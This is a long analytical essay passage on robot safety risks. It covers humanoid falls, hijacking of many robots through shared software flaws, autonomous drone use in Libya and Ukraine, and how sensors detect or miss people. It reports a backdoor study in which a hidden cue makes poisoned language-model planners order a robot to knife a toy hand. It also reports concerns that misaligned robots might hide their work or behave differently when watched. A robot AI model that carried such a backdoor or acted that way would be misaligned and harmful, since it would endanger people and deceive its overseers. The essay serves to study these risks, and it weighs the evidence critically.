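A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, argues that humanoids are nothing special in the short term, because physically separating dangerous robots from their coworkers is already accepted practice in robotics. Work is under way to extend industrial safety standards to humanoids, and the commenter calls 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot that can safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. Brooks replied that all future timelines are conservative until they are not, and the 24 months have not yet passed.

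Separation is the strongest part of this reply, since a humanoid can't fall on people who are kept out of its reach. It works less well when someone has to approach the robot to attend to it. Layne recommends shutting off all power and locking the controls before anyone enters the robot's area, but a standing humanoid may need support or a safe resting position first. Separation also removes much of the reason for building humanoids. Brooks points out that their makers justify the human shape by saying the robots will work in spaces built for people, and in home care they would have to touch and support the people they look after.

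Makers can also slow their robots down, which works very well against collisions and kicks but does almost nothing to soften a fall.

Better balance makes falls rarer but does not reduce the force of each one. In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 humanoids, each walking two hours a day and falling once every 1,000 hours of walking, there would be 20 falls a day. If engineers made falls ten times rarer, there would be two a day, but the number would return to 20 if the fleet grew tenfold.

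Growth that fast is plausible, at least for performing robots. 中国新闻周刊 cites a forecast that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. The manager of an amusement park told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can go into the business, and that operators don't know what level of safety they have to meet. His park forbids large, fast movements while a robot interacts with children, and has staff clear the area before any big move.

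## The view that hijacked general-purpose robots could do harm on a large scale

Vermeer and colleagues worry that someone could take over a great many robots at once to hurt people, whereas each accident at a robot show involved a single machine whose operators meant no harm.

Their argument depends on robots sharing software. If thousands of robots have the same security flaw, an attacker who finds it could send new instructions to all of them. Very capable AI could make this worse by helping to break into the robots and then directing them. They write that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

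An attacker using someone else's robot could also hurt people with less risk of being injured or identified. Vermeer and colleagues imagine AI agents that hijack robots for hire.

### Why they fear one combination of abilities

The robots in their worst cases are highly mobile, dexterous and able to run artificial general intelligence (AGI) on board.

Mobility lets a hijacked robot reach people and places its owner never sent it to. Dexterous manipulation lets it use things made for human hands, such as door handles and tools, so it can do harm that it could not do with its body alone.

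A robot that runs its AI onboard can keep going after someone jams its signals or unplugs the router. It also doesn't need an operator. Steering 10,000 robots at once by remote control would take about 10,000 people, but robots that can work out the details themselves need only an instruction.

The abilities that would make general-purpose robots dangerous if hijacked also make them useful, so Vermeer and colleagues don't want to ban them everywhere. They concede that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

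### Who might attack, and how much harm they could do

Vermeer and colleagues sort the threats by attacker and severity. In simplified form, their table looks like this:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | Stalking, extortion | One or a few assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised group | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
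| Hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

"General warfare" here means turning robots already inside a country against it, since the paper leaves out robots built for war.

The table shows what each attacker might try but not how likely any of it is. The attacks also require very different abilities. Stalking requires a camera and some way to follow a person, while an insurgency requires robots that keep working for weeks against people who are trying to stop them.

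Vermeer and colleagues imagine a catastrophic attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, with fires and chemical releases at fuel storage sites while driverless vehicles and locomotives block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container capacity.

Much of that scenario relies on vehicles, which don't need hands or AGI to be dangerous. A 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 13 metres per second, or about 30 miles per hour, has

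½ × 2,000 × 13² = 169,000 joules

of kinetic energy. A 90-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 metre per second has 45. The combination that Vermeer and colleagues fear most would make robots more versatile, but an attacker could do serious harm without it.

### How many robots there are

Vermeer and colleagues point out that robots will vastly outnumber the officials responsible for protecting people from them. But their chart compares robots worldwide with one country's federal workforce, and it counts warehouse robots, driverless vehicles and drones together. The number of robots with the abilities needed to harm people matters more for judging the danger.

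Most robots don't have arms or legs. Manufacturers shipped 30.3 million home cleaning robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to market research firm IDC's figures in 凤凰网's *IDC：今年前三季度全球家用清洁机器人出货3034.2万台，同比增长18.6%* (2026). Of these, 21.6 million were vacuum cleaners, and most of the others mow lawns or clean windows and pools. Very few of these cleaning robots have an arm, and almost none have legs.

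In the same nine months, manufacturers shipped just over 38,000 humanoids, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), which cites the research firm Counterpoint. That is about one for every 570 robot vacuums. Adding IDC's estimate of 18,000 for 2025, reported by CGTN (2026), and about 3,000 for 2024 gives a world total of roughly 60,000 humanoids.

These counts are approximate. IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids for the first half of 2026, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000, and TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100. The figures differ possibly because firms disagree about what a humanoid is. The range of AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, includes half-size and wheeled robots (Gizmochina, 2026).

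Full-size humanoids are even scarcer. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size. If that share held across the industry, fewer than 10,000 of the 38,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 would be full-size.

Few of them are in the United States, the country Vermeer and colleagues write about. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) probably refers to robots delivered within China, since Chinese companies' market share is higher, about 95%. If so, the rest of the world received only about 5,500 humanoids in six months.

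Onboard computing is probably the rarest of the three abilities. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the AI models that control robots are too large to run entirely on board, so the robots rely on computers elsewhere. AGI would probably need far more computing than those models do. Attackers could tamper with a robot's connection to distant computers, but whoever runs those computers can cut off a hijacked robot.

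The robots in the worst scenarios barely exist yet, but Vermeer and colleagues are warning about future robots and want governments to act while designs are still easy to change. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, about 28 times as many as in 2025. DIGITIMES reports that most of the recent growth came from shops, theme parks and public places, where a hijacked robot would have many people within reach.

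### Whether one flaw gives control of many robots

Security researchers have been finding flaws in robots for years. In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, Cerrudo and Apa (2017) of the security firm IOActive reported nearly 50 in products from six companies. Some of the flaws would have let an outsider take full control of a robot. The two researchers described their testing as much less than a full audit.

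Later that year, IOActive overrode the safety features of factory robot arms that work beside people without a cage. According to Engadget (2017), the firm said the arms were strong enough to fracture a skull even at low speed. Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017) adds that attackers could have used several consumer robots to spy on their owners.

Those findings show that insecure robots were common in 2017, but not that an attacker could have taken over many at once. Two more recent cases come closer to showing this.

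In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in four robots from the Chinese company Unitree: the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the flaw gave attackers complete control of a robot, and that one compromised robot could compromise others nearby without human help. All Unitree models use software descended from the same code, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws. This closely resembles what Vermeer and colleagues describe.

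The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July, according to Red Hot Cyber. One of the researchers said the flaw could let an attacker stop owners from installing a fix.

But nobody has shown the flaw spreading through robots in use. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that its spread would depend on how owners had set up their robots and whether they had updated them. Distance also matters, because a flaw that passes between nearby robots could spread through a rental company's storeroom in minutes but would have trouble crossing a city where the robots are kilometres apart.

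In the other case, in February 2026, a developer found a flaw that gave him remote control of about 7,000 DJI robot vacuums around the world, along with their cameras and microphones, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports that he found it by accident while trying to steer his own vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DJI then issued a fix.

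The DJI case is the best evidence that one flaw can give one person control of thousands of robots. The danger was mainly to privacy, because the vacuums could do little physical harm. If each weighed 4 kilograms and moved at 0.3 metres per second, all 7,000 together would have had about 1,260 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as the one humanoid that won the Beijing half-marathon.

A flaw in a popular humanoid could matter much more. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about three-quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Unitree shipped just over 7,000, about as many as the vacuums in the DJI case. When so few companies make most of the robots, a shared flaw is more damaging, but fewer companies have to fix it.

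The US government has accepted a version of the argument. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) generally barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the US market. It acted on a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could spy on Americans using data from such robots or "remotely commandeer the robots". The rule covers robot vacuums as well as humanoids, although IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) predicts that it will affect humanoids most. It doesn't apply to robots people already own or models the FCC had already approved.

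The FCC's decision to restrict new foreign robots adds little new evidence of physical danger. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) reports that the finding behind it rests partly on a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor maps from thousands of household robots, which is evidence of spying. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* calls the decision preventive and notes that the FCC named no confirmed campaign against robots in use.

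### The robot that attacked a toy hand

In October 2026, headlines such as Koetsier's (2026) *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* described a hacked humanoid stabbing a "human" hand in a test. The research behind them, which the robotics conference IROS accepted for its 2026 meeting, is more modest.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tampered with software that turns a spoken or written request into a list of steps for a robot. The software behaved normally until a request contained a hidden cue, and then it produced a harmful plan. They demonstrated this on a real robot, an industrial arm on a wheeled base with a camera overhead. When they asked it to serve an apple, the robot put a toy apple on a chopping board, picked up a toy knife and used it on a toy hand.

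The cue worked at least 97% of the time on each of the seven language models tested. But that figure measures how often the software wrote the harmful plan, not how often a robot could carry it out. In a simulated home, harmless plans from five of the tampered models had average success rates ranging from about 45% to 71%. The toy hand also stayed still, whereas a person would move theirs away.

The attack would be hard for an owner to notice, because the tampered models did about as well on ordinary requests as untampered ones. But the attacker has to supply the training data or have access to the training itself while someone is adapting the software for the robot's job, and later has to get the cue into a request. The experiment shows that a hidden fault in planning software can affect a robot's physical actions, but it is not evidence that the robot could hurt someone who pulled away.

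### Threats that need no hijacker

Researchers who surveyed malicious uses of AI in 2018 expected physical defences against robots to remain imperfect for a long time. Detecting and intercepting robots is expensive, so airports and military bases can afford it but most ordinary crowded places can't. The researchers also noted that people were still piloting most robots, and expected greater autonomy to let one person or a small group with bad intentions do more damage.

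Eight years later, Sinha and colleagues consider hijackers too, but also owners who misuse their own robots and robots whose behaviour conflicts with people's values. They discuss whether misaligned robots, deployed by the thousand, would deceive people, gather resources or coordinate with each other. Their examples include a cleaning robot that sweeps rubbish under a rug and robots that behave differently when someone is watching. The evidence they cite for deception and hidden coordination comes mainly from AI systems without bodies, so it is uncertain how far it applies to robots.

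Owner misuse, hijacking and misalignment can affect different numbers of robots. An owner who misuses a robot usually controls only one or two, while a hijacker can control as many as share the same security flaw. Misalignment in a widely used AI model could affect every robot that runs it, including robots from rival manufacturers. Better passwords would not prevent this, because it doesn't require a break-in.

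Hidden faults like the one in the toy-hand experiment could spread in the same way. Sinha and colleagues warn that robot builders often start from large AI models trained on internet data that they can't fully inspect. A robot could therefore inherit a fault its manufacturer doesn't know about.

### A hijacked robot still has the same body

Sceptics can reply that hijacking changes who gives the orders but not what the robot can do. Munroe's objections to a robot uprising therefore mostly apply to hijacked robots too. A hijacked vacuum still can't climb an ordinary staircase, and a hijacked G1 still has to stop and cool down after a few minutes of work.

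The reply is right about motors, batteries and legs but wrong about limits that exist only in software. IOActive's work on factory arms showed that an attacker may be able to remove those limits. A robot that has always moved slowly and gently around its owner may be able to move much faster and with much more force.

Controlling many robots is also harder than sending them all the same command. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, point out that the same action can have very different results depending on the robot's position and surroundings. An order to walk forward and swing an arm might injure someone in one home and hit a wardrobe in another. An attacker wouldn't have this problem if the robots could adapt to each room themselves, which is another reason onboard AI matters so much to the argument.

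Even so, an attack on a large scale can fail almost everywhere and still hurt many people. Suppose, to invent some figures, that an attacker takes over 7,000 humanoids. One in five is switched on and charged, one in four of those is near a person, and one in ten of those succeeds in injuring someone:

7,000 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 35 injuries.

If the attack failed for 99.5% of the robots and 35 people were hurt, that would be terrible, but far short of general warfare.

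Surprise would help the attacker most at the start, when people have no reason to run from a robot they trust. Once the news spreads, people can leave the room, lock the robot in or switch it off before it moves. This makes the sudden attacks in the table more plausible than the campaigns and insurgencies, which would need robots to keep succeeding after everyone had been warned.

Switching robots off creates its own problem, however. After the first attack, nobody would know which of the remaining robots were safe, so people might have to stop using all of them. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over much of the work of repairing infrastructure by then, there might not be enough trained people left to do it.

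## The view that small flying robots are already dangerous enough

People who hold the fourth view expect attackers to use flying robots, because a hijacked humanoid would have to open doors, climb stairs and keep its balance. TNW's *A beginner’s guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020) argues that killing people is "far too simple a task to require giant mechanized monsters", and that a government could probably build thousands of tiny flying killers for the cost of one humanoid.

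A small aircraft has little force of its own. A half-kilogram drone flying at 10 metres per second has

½ × 0.5 × 10² = 25 joules

of kinetic energy, as much as a 50-kilogram humanoid at a slow walk. A weapon makes up for that, so the view applies mainly to armed drones. Someone who hijacked 7,000 camera drones would have 7,000 flying cameras, and would still need to get hold of the weapons.

The modest form of this view is that armed drones with human pilots are already very dangerous, and the war in Ukraine has shown that they are. The stronger form is that drones that choose their own victims might let a few people kill thousands. Choussat (2026) argues in the newsletter AI Frontiers that most of the technology for such weapons already exists and that defences against drones have serious limits.

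### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

The best-known case for the ambitious form of this view is *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released it in November 2017 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. In the film, an executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill, and boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones on politicians and student activists. Russell told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he wrote a one-page outline for the film, but little of it survived (Crowder 2017).

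Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, replied a month later in IEEE Spectrum. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film great propaganda but "very much science fiction". Russell and three co-authors answered in January 2018 with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'—A Response* (Russell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2018).

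Both sides agreed that engineers could build such weapons. Scharre even thought that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop", as quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). He disputed four other assumptions, which he rated from questionable to "completely fanciful": that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments couldn't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks.

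On production, Russell and his co-authors replied that manufacturers were already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small anti-personnel drone, and that its users could target civilians with it. They also cited a 2016 US military test in which three jets released 103 very small drones. They expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller, cheaper and far more numerous. Neither example quite matched the weapons in the film, because the Switchblade needed a radio link to its operator and the 103 drones were unarmed.

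Scharre wrote that chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film, and that the US government was working on many other ways to stop small drones. Russell and his co-authors replied by citing the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. The British had a strong motive to find a defence, but after 40,000 bomber sorties their countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, worse than nine months earlier. The comparison shows that a strong motive doesn't guarantee a quick defence. It is less convincing for very small drones, because chicken wire might stop one but wouldn't stop a bomber.

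The dispute about terrorists was partly about money. Russell and his co-authors thought that mass-produced autonomous drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that the Islamic State group could probably have bought millions of them on a black market with its 2015 budget of about $2 billion. Buying two million at $1,000 each would have taken the whole budget. A tenth of it would still have bought 200,000 at that price, so the weak point in the argument is the assumption that someone would sell them.

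Russell and his co-authors mainly argued that remote control takes roughly one person per machine, as with hijacked robots, whereas a handful of people could launch as many autonomous drones as they could buy. They called this "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". They are right about supervision, but somebody still has to buy, store, transport and launch the drones without getting caught.

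Scharre seems to have identified the real disagreement in his February 2018 reply, introduced by CNAS (2018), the think tank where he works. He wrote that people who agree on what is technically possible can still disagree about what will happen, because that depends on politics and how institutions react. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018), he pointed to a recent attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 home-made drones. He predicted more such attacks by non-state groups, with more drones and more autonomy, but thought they were unlikely to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

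### What the UN panel reported about Libya

The first widely reported test of the argument came from Libya. In March 2021, a UN Panel of Experts described how the UN-backed government's forces had routed commander Khalifa Haftar's troops a year earlier. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops, according to the text reproduced in Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

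Several news outlets concluded that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. The panel had not gone that far:

- It attributed the attacks to remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, without separating what each had done.
- It described how the weapons had been programmed, but not whether they were running without a link when they attacked.
- It did not state that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) makes the same point.

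The panel did mention "significant casualties", but the phrase appears to refer to Haftar's air-defence systems. An article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reproduces, took it to mean losses among his troops.

Experts disagree about the evidence. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical, noting that the battle also involved fire from long-range missiles and howitzers. The manufacturer denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, although the company had advertised machine learning that could respond to vehicles and people.

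The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence for either side. Kallenborn explained that better evidence may be hard to get because a Kargu-2 acting on its own looks exactly like one with a pilot.

### Three degrees of autonomy in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced much more evidence, but most of it is about drones with human pilots. Three kinds of drone are easy to confuse.

| Kind of drone | Who chooses the target | Who steers the last stretch | Use in Ukraine by 2026 |
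| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote-controlled | A person | A person | Very common |
| Self-steering at the end | A person | Software | Common since 2025 |
| Self-selecting | Software | Software | A few reported cases, all disputed or unconfirmed |

Almost all the drones used in the war's first three years were remote-controlled. Ukraine's forces bought their first 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country made about two million drones, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The purchase was equal to about 0.5% of that year's production. Ukraine built its drone AI by retraining publicly available models on front-line combat data, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

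Both armies wanted drones that could steer themselves during the last part of the flight, because jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. Early versions worked badly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment into a pile of debris. Both sides turned instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. By July 2026, the military newsletter Trench Art was reporting that software steering had largely solved the jamming problem for Ukraine. The software had spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range ones in 2026.

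Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. It concludes that nobody yet has a weapon that navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a human pilot. One developer disagreed slightly, saying that both sides already had the capability but rarely used it, and that he expected wider use within 18 months. A Ukrainian officer said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.

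Two reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that such drones have already killed people. In June, New Scientist reported a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten drones flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which calls the test a one-off. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it and officially maintains that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

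The other report describes an attack that killed three civilians on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and crashed into a wall. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of a New York Times investigation. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the investigators found readable object-recognition software in the wreckage.

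This is better evidence than exists for Libya, because the investigators had the drone. Its software shows that it could classify what its camera saw, but is weaker evidence that no person had picked the petrol station as the target. The investigators also belong to one side in the war. The drone missed the petrol station, but three people still died. An armed drone can kill people even if it fails at the last step, which is rarely true of an unarmed robot.

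### How many casualties drones cause

Most estimates attribute 70% to 80% of casualties in Ukraine to drones. A Latvian intelligence service gave that range in January 2026 for the dead and injured on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). The share of losses caused by drones rose from less than 10% in 2022 to about 80% in 2025, according to the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), cited in The Public's *drones have become the main force in the war in Ukraine*.

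The evidence for these figures is weaker than their agreement suggests. Gigafact (2026), a fact-checking organisation, found that the widely repeated 70% rests mainly on statements by Ukrainian officials rather than verified data. Ifri (2026) drew on open sources, defence technology data and interviews, which are useful for studying weapons but are a poor basis for counting casualties. The Institute for the Study of War also cites a figure of 70%, but it covers injuries near the city of Pokrovsk and comes from a single unnamed medical facility, which can count only the people who reach it alive.

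The UN has better data on civilians. Gigafact reports that UN monitors attributed 34% of civilian casualties in April 2026 to short-range drones and another 43% to long-range missiles and drones combined, so the share for all drones was between 34% and 77%.

Only very large errors would overturn the conclusion that drones have become one of the main causes of death and injury in this war. But a high share of casualties doesn't mean that each drone is likely to succeed. If an army launched a million attack drones and 85% of them failed, 150,000 would still hit something. The share also depends on the other weapons available. *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish research institute OSW, explains that Ukraine turned to drones partly to offset Russia's advantage in artillery.

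The figures also don't show that autonomous robots are dangerous, because people were steering nearly all the drones during much of the period covered. There is strong evidence in the figures that a small aircraft can reach and kill people, but almost none that it can find them by itself.

### How much autonomy improves the odds

The best available figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Taking the middle of each range, the average number of drones needed for one success falls from

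1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7

to

1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3.

Bondar calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but that is the low end of what her ranges imply. An increase from 20% to 70% is a factor of 3.5, and an increase from 10% to 80% is a factor of eight.

A person still chooses the target in these attacks, so the higher success rate measures how well software completes a human's plan. The standard for success is also fairly loose. Bondar writes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect some of these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius". People who run or take cover are harder to hit than a parked vehicle, and in 2025 Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine's AI drones still couldn't reliably hit moving targets.

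The starting rate of 10–20% is low largely because of jamming and unskilled pilots. Without jamming, a competent pilot should do much better, so autonomy should add much less. The gain could be small for a single drone over an undefended town. Autonomy would matter more to an attacker who wanted to launch more drones than they had pilots.

### Which predictions held up

Drone production rose dramatically, as Russell and his co-authors predicted, but they expected this to happen only once autonomy let one operator launch thousands of drones. Ukraine was already making about two million a year when only one in 200 had any AI enhancement. Governments wanted cheap armed drones badly enough to train pilots to fly them one at a time.

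Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. Taken literally, that doubt has held up, since the drones in Ukraine are mostly larger ones that armies use against soldiers and vehicles. But small killer drones have not remained scarce, and anyone who took him to mean they would was badly misled.

Both sides can find support in the evidence on defences. Countermeasures work. Jamming helped keep success rates down to 10–20%, and Tu.no illustrates its report with a remote-controlled Russian drone caught in a net over a road. But two armies with strong reasons to stop drones have not prevented them from causing most of the casualties, which is close to what Russell and his co-authors argued from the Blitz. Scharre said in Breaking Defense (2019) that a bigger threat gives people more incentive to invest in countermeasures. That was true, but successful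 jamming also gave drone makers an incentive to build drones that don't need a signal.

Scharre's forecast about non-state groups looks accurate so far. Surgeons in the Sahel now describe drone injuries from terrorism in *The Evolution of Terrorism‐Related Injuries in the Sahel*. No known attack has matched the scale of the one in the film. Nobody can tell from a wound whether a pilot or software steered the drone, so the injuries are better evidence for his prediction of more attacks than for his prediction of more autonomy.

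No one has tested the central claim of Russell and his co-authors, that a few people could launch almost unlimited numbers of autonomous weapons. The reported test near Bakhmut used ten drones. Eight years without a massacre by drone swarm is only weak evidence for Scharre's view, because for most of that time drones that select their own targets were too unreliable for anyone to want thousands of them.

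### From the front line to attacks on civilians

The drones in Ukraine rely on a very large organisation, with factories, trained crews and a steady supply of replacements. That supply lets an army lose six drones for every hit, which a small group couldn't sustain. A small group would also struggle to learn from failure as armies do. Pilots at the front fly again the next day and pass on what went wrong, while a group that attacks civilians may get one or two attempts before the police find it.

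Mass production is also hard to hide. Russell himself told Breaking Defense that the need for it is the main barrier to swarms of tiny drones. He wants a treaty to keep that barrier in place, although no treaty could stop everyone who wants to make a few drones.

Developing the software also takes resources that few groups have. According to Euromaidan Press, thousands of drones record terabytes of footage in Ukraine every day, and sorting and labelling it is among the most expensive parts of building military AI. This limit could weaken quickly, because anyone who obtains the finished software doesn't have to repeat the work.

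In other ways, civilians are easier targets than soldiers. Soldiers at the front watch for drones and have jammers and nets, while people at an outdoor market have no such defenses and no reason to expect drones. Armies also hold back from letting drones choose targets, partly because the drones might hit their own side. An attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt could use software that no army would accept.

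How well the evidence applies to a place therefore depends on who might attack it. It applies almost directly to people in Zaporizhzhia, who are within reach of an army at war. For a city far from any war, the 13 home-made drones in Syria are a more realistic guide to what a small group could launch than the two million that Ukraine made in a year.

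## Can robots find and recognise people who avoid them?

An armed drone can hurt someone only once something has found that person, and in Ukraine human pilots have done most of the finding. An autonomous robot has to do it with its own sensors and software, which involves four different tasks:

- Detection: establishing that a person is there at all.
- Identification: telling that person from everyone else.
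- Tracking: following the same person from moment to moment, including when they pass behind something.
- Prediction: estimating where the person will go while they are out of sight.

A robot can be excellent at one of the tasks involved in finding people and bad at the others. A person who lies still under a bed is trying to avoid detection, while one who slips into a crowd is hoping the robot is poor at identifying people, and one who runs round a corner is hoping it is poor at tracking them and predicting where they will go.

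### What each kind of sensor contributes

| Sensor | In the dark | In fog, rain or snow | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary camera | Needs a light source | Loses contrast | Glare and camouflage |
| Depth camera | Depends on the type | Loses accuracy | Large errors at long range |
| Laser scanner | Works | Loses many measurements | Gaps between beams |
| Thermal camera | Works well | Loses range | Warm surroundings and glass |
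| Radar | Works | Works | Coarse outlines |

Ordinary cameras capture the most detail, including the faces and colours that help to identify people, but they capture less detail at a distance. If a camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 110 degrees, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 150 pixels high at 5 metres and 15 pixels high at 50 metres. Fifteen pixels may be enough to detect the person, but their head is only about two pixels high, far too few to identify them. A lens with a narrower view gives more detail but covers less of the surroundings.

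Many depth cameras have two lenses and calculate distance from how far an object shifts between the two images. Distant objects shift less, so the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. An error of 2 centimetres at 2 metres becomes about 2 metres at 20 metres.

A laser scanner, or lidar, times how long a pulse of light takes to reach something and return. If a pulse returns after a ten-millionth of a second, the object is

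300,000,000 metres per second × 0.0000001 seconds ÷ 2 = 15 metres away.

*AD²* (2026), a study of threats to driverless cars' vision, lists dark surfaces, shiny surfaces and gaps between scan layers among lidar's weak points. If the layers are 2 degrees apart, the gaps are about 0.7 metres high at 20 metres, so a person lying flat could fit between two layers.

Fog, rain, sleet and snow also block or scatter lidar pulses, and *RADE-Net* (2026) reports that lidar's performance then drops drastically. The same weather has a negligible effect on radar, according to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026). Wood is almost transparent to radar, so a wooden fence that hides someone from a camera may not hide them from radar. But radar gives only coarse shapes, as *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes, so it is little use for identifying anyone.

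Thermal cameras rely on heat contrast, which is often strong outdoors, especially in low light, according to *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026). The contrast is weaker when the surroundings are close to skin temperature, and ordinary window glass blocks most of the infrared radiation these cameras measure.

Sensors can also miss people who aren't trying to hide. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, tested automatic braking in three cars using a dummy pedestrian in four outfits, according to Carscoops. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that reflective clothing, which makes people stand out to human drivers, may make them invisible to some braking systems. Automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% in general but has a negligible effect on dark roads,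 according to Carrier Management (2025). A car that fails to detect people would be worse at chasing them but more likely to run them over by mistake.

### The Marines who beat Squad X

Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes the best-known test of hiding from a machine. The Squad X programme at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, was developing sensors to warn small units when people approached in complex urban surroundings. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to train its software to recognise people.

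On the seventh day, the Marines put the robot in the centre of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it before it detected them, according to Business Insider. Phil Root, a deputy director at DARPA, told Scharre that the robot detected none of the eight Marines.

Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and walked along behind it, with only his smile visible.

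Scharre, quoted in Futurism's *Marines evaded military robot hiding inside cardboard box*, attributes the robot's failure to detect the Marines to training examples that showed people walking. A detector learns whatever patterns separate people from the background in its examples. If everyone in those examples is walking upright, the patterns may identify all of them but miss someone who is rolling. Scharre calls this mismatch between training data and later conditions distributional shift.

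The tricks probably worked for somewhat different reasons. The somersaulting Marines were in plain view, so better training examples could have fixed that failure. The box and the tree hid most of the human shape, so to catch those Marines the software would have needed to recognise that boxes and fir trees don't normally cross roads.

### Why the test can't settle the question

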